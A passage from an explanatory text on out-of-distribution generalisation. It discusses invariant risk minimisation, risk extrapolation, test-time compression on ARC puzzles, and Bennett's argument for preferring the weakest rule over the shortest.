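Suppose the cow photographs come from two regions. In the first, 95 per cent of the animals stand on their usual background, and in the second, 90 per cent do. A rule based on background is therefore wrong on 5 per cent of photographs in the first region and 10 per cent in the second. A rule based on shape is wrong on 10 per cent in both, because some of the animals are far away. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it selects the background rule, which has an average error of 7.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the shape rule.

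Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation* in 2019 as a way to find features for which the same classifier works best in every environment. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and a green background means a 95 per cent chance of a cow in one region and a 90 per cent chance in another. The best prediction from the background then differs between the regions, while the best prediction from shape is the same in both, so the method keeps shape.

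*Risk extrapolation*, whose worst-case version an earlier section described, also has a simpler form. It adds a penalty for uneven errors:

objective = sum of the errors in all environments + β × variance of those errors

The developer chooses β. The background rule has a sum of 0.15 and a variance of 0.000625, while the shape rule has a sum of 0.20 and a variance of 0. With β = 100, the totals are 0.2125 and 0.20, so the method selects the shape rule. In a third region where only 10 per cent of the animals stand on their usual background, the shape rule has an error of 10 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the background rule.

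Both methods need training environments that differ in the relevant way. If the background were equally reliable in both regions, neither method would push the network to stop using it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* explains that invariant risk minimisation isn't designed to help when only the mix of inputs changes, whereas risk extrapolation can help. It also explains that risk extrapolation can't distinguish an environment the network has learned badly from one that is inherently harder. If one region is foggy, the penalty may push the network to do equally badly in the clear one.

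In that paper's own experiments, which included coloured digits and simulated robots, risk extrapolation did significantly better than invariant risk minimisation when both kinds of change occurred together. But in 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz tested many such methods on seven collections of images and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any of them.

One likely reason is that large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. Their training errors are then close to zero in every environment, so the variance between environments is too, whichever features the networks rely on. Another is that the developer has to choose β. Without data from the new environment, they can only judge by performance in the old ones, where β = 0 and the background rule look best. If they use data from the new environment, they are no longer testing whether the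 method copes with an unknown change.

### Compressing the test case itself

Solomonoff's predictor recovers from a change because it never stops learning. Other systems can also learn during a test if the test case contains information about its own rule. An ARC puzzle comes with a few solved examples, and the best entry in the 2024 competition continued to train its networks on them during the test.

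In 2025 Isaac Liao and Albert Gu took this idea to its limit with a system that trains only on the puzzle it is solving. For each puzzle, it starts a new network with random parameters and searches for the shortest code from which the network can regenerate all the grids, counting both the code and any corrections. The answer grid is missing, so there is nothing to correct it against, and the system uses whatever the network generates there as its answer. With about 76,000 parameters, this method solved roughly 20 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC.

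Three examples are far too few for the Occam bound to guarantee anything, but they contain a lot of information. A grid of 100 cells in ten colours takes 332 bits, so three grids take about 1,000. If a 100-bit rule turns all three inputs into the right outputs, the match cannot be a coincidence. The rule may still be wrong, for instance because it relies on a blue square that appears in all three examples but has nothing to do with the solution.

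This system scored 20 per cent, well below Claude Opus 5's 97.5 per cent, but it could not have retrieved an answer from anywhere. The puzzle supplied its data, and its only advance preparation was in its design. Liao and Gu built the network so that rotating a grid or exchanging its colours makes little difference, which gives many ARC rules short descriptions.

Another approach changes the input rather than the model. In *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) randomly alter the preceding text before the model predicts the next word, for example by inserting synonyms, both in training and in use. If the new text resembles something in the training data, the altered version may be close to a case the model knows. They prove that a model that extrapolates poorly can extrapolate perfectly with a suitable method of altering the text,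 and they report consistent gains in experiments.

The claim depends mostly on which alterations count as "suitable". Replacing "cow" with "cattle" is harmless, but dropping a "not" reverses the meaning, and telling the difference requires knowing the subject. Cen and colleagues also count a text as outside the support if it didn't occur in training, so much of what they call extrapolation concerns inputs that may be quite ordinary.

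### The weakest rule instead of the shortest

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues that preferring short rules is a mistake. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), he proposes that a learner should choose the rule that excludes the least while still getting the known cases right. He sums this up as "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

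A doorman who has seen people in suits admitted on a Monday might conclude "admit people in suits on Mondays" or "admit people in suits". The second rule is shorter, and it is also weaker, meaning that it permits everything the first does and more. Dropping a condition usually makes a rule both shorter and weaker, so preferring short rules and preferring weak ones often lead to the same choice. They lead to different choices when the weaker rule is longer, as "admit people in suits or uniforms" is compared with "admit people in suits". A short statement can also be strong. Bennett's example "all things are blue crabs" rules out almost everything.

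Bennett starts with a finite vocabulary of basic facts. A statement is a set of these facts that can be true together, and the *weakness* of a rule is the number of possible statements that contain it. In one of his examples, a one-term rule and a two-term rule both handle the known cases. The shorter rule is compatible with two of the language's six full descriptions of a situation, and the longer rule with four. A learner that minimises length chooses the shorter rule, while one that maximises weakness chooses the longer rule.

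He then proves that the weakest rule is the most likely to generalise. Suppose ten statements lie beyond the known cases, and any subset of them could belong to the full task. That gives 2^10 possibilities, which he assumes are equally likely. A rule that permits six of the statements covers 2^6 of the possibilities, or one in 16, while a rule that permits three covers one in 128.

This proof depends heavily on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely, which resembles the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, object to applying that assumption to real problems, which produce simple data far more often than a uniform choice would. If simple tasks are more common, a proof that weights all tasks equally doesn't show which rule will do best on them.

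Weakness also does little to separate the background rule from the shape rule in the cow example. Each rule gives exactly one answer for every photograph, so both permit the same number of pairs of photograph and answer. Bennett's measure also counts partial descriptions, so it might still separate the two rules, but which one it favoured would depend on the vocabulary. A weaker rule than either would give the answer "cow" only when shape and background agree. That may well be the rule that the training data best justify, but it would leave the cow on the beach unclassified.

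Bennett's experiments used tables of binary addition and multiplication, each with 16 entries written as eight-bit strings. A program was given some of the entries and derived the weakest rule and the shortest rule that fitted them. It then used each rule to fill in one missing bit in each of the 16 entries. The results table gives the percentage of trials in which a rule got every entry right.

| Entries seen, out of 16 | Addition, weakest rule | Addition, shortest rule | Multiplication, weakest rule | Multiplication, shortest rule |
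|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 27 | 13 | 16 | 8 |
| 14 | 68 | 24 | 46 | 21 |

The weakest rule did better in every row, and the differences with 14 entries are far too large to be due to chance. In his 2023 paper, Bennett states that the weakest rule succeeded at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest rule. In his 2024 paper, he calls this a "110 - 500% improvement", which overstates the result because 1.1 times the rate is a 10 per cent improvement. The factor of 5 comes from success rates of 5 and 1 per cent, both with wide margins of error.

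"Shortest" here also refers only to the length of logical formulas about individual bits, and a rule that is long in that form may be very short in Python. *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) calls this measure the closest analogue to compression that its framework allows. The experiments therefore show that one measure of length did worse than weakness, but they don't show that compression is the wrong goal.

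Bennett accepts that short rules tend to generalise, and his 2024 paper offers an explanation. If the vocabulary contained every possible fact, each rule could be a single term, and all rules would be equally short. Real vocabularies are finite, and a process that rewards versatility, such as natural selection, will give the most widely useful rules the shortest forms. Short rules then tend to succeed because a rule's length and its success both depend on how useful it is. Similarly, common words tend to be short, but their shortness isn't what makes them common. This explanation is close to the view that a learner does well when its language makes useful rules short, and someone can accept it and still favour compression.

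His experiments can't show which preference works better when conditions change, because the entries the program hadn't seen came from the same small tables as the ones it had, and so weren't out-of-distribution. A more relevant test would derive both kinds of rule from data that contains a shortcut, as Li and Webb's prompts did, and then reverse the shortcut.
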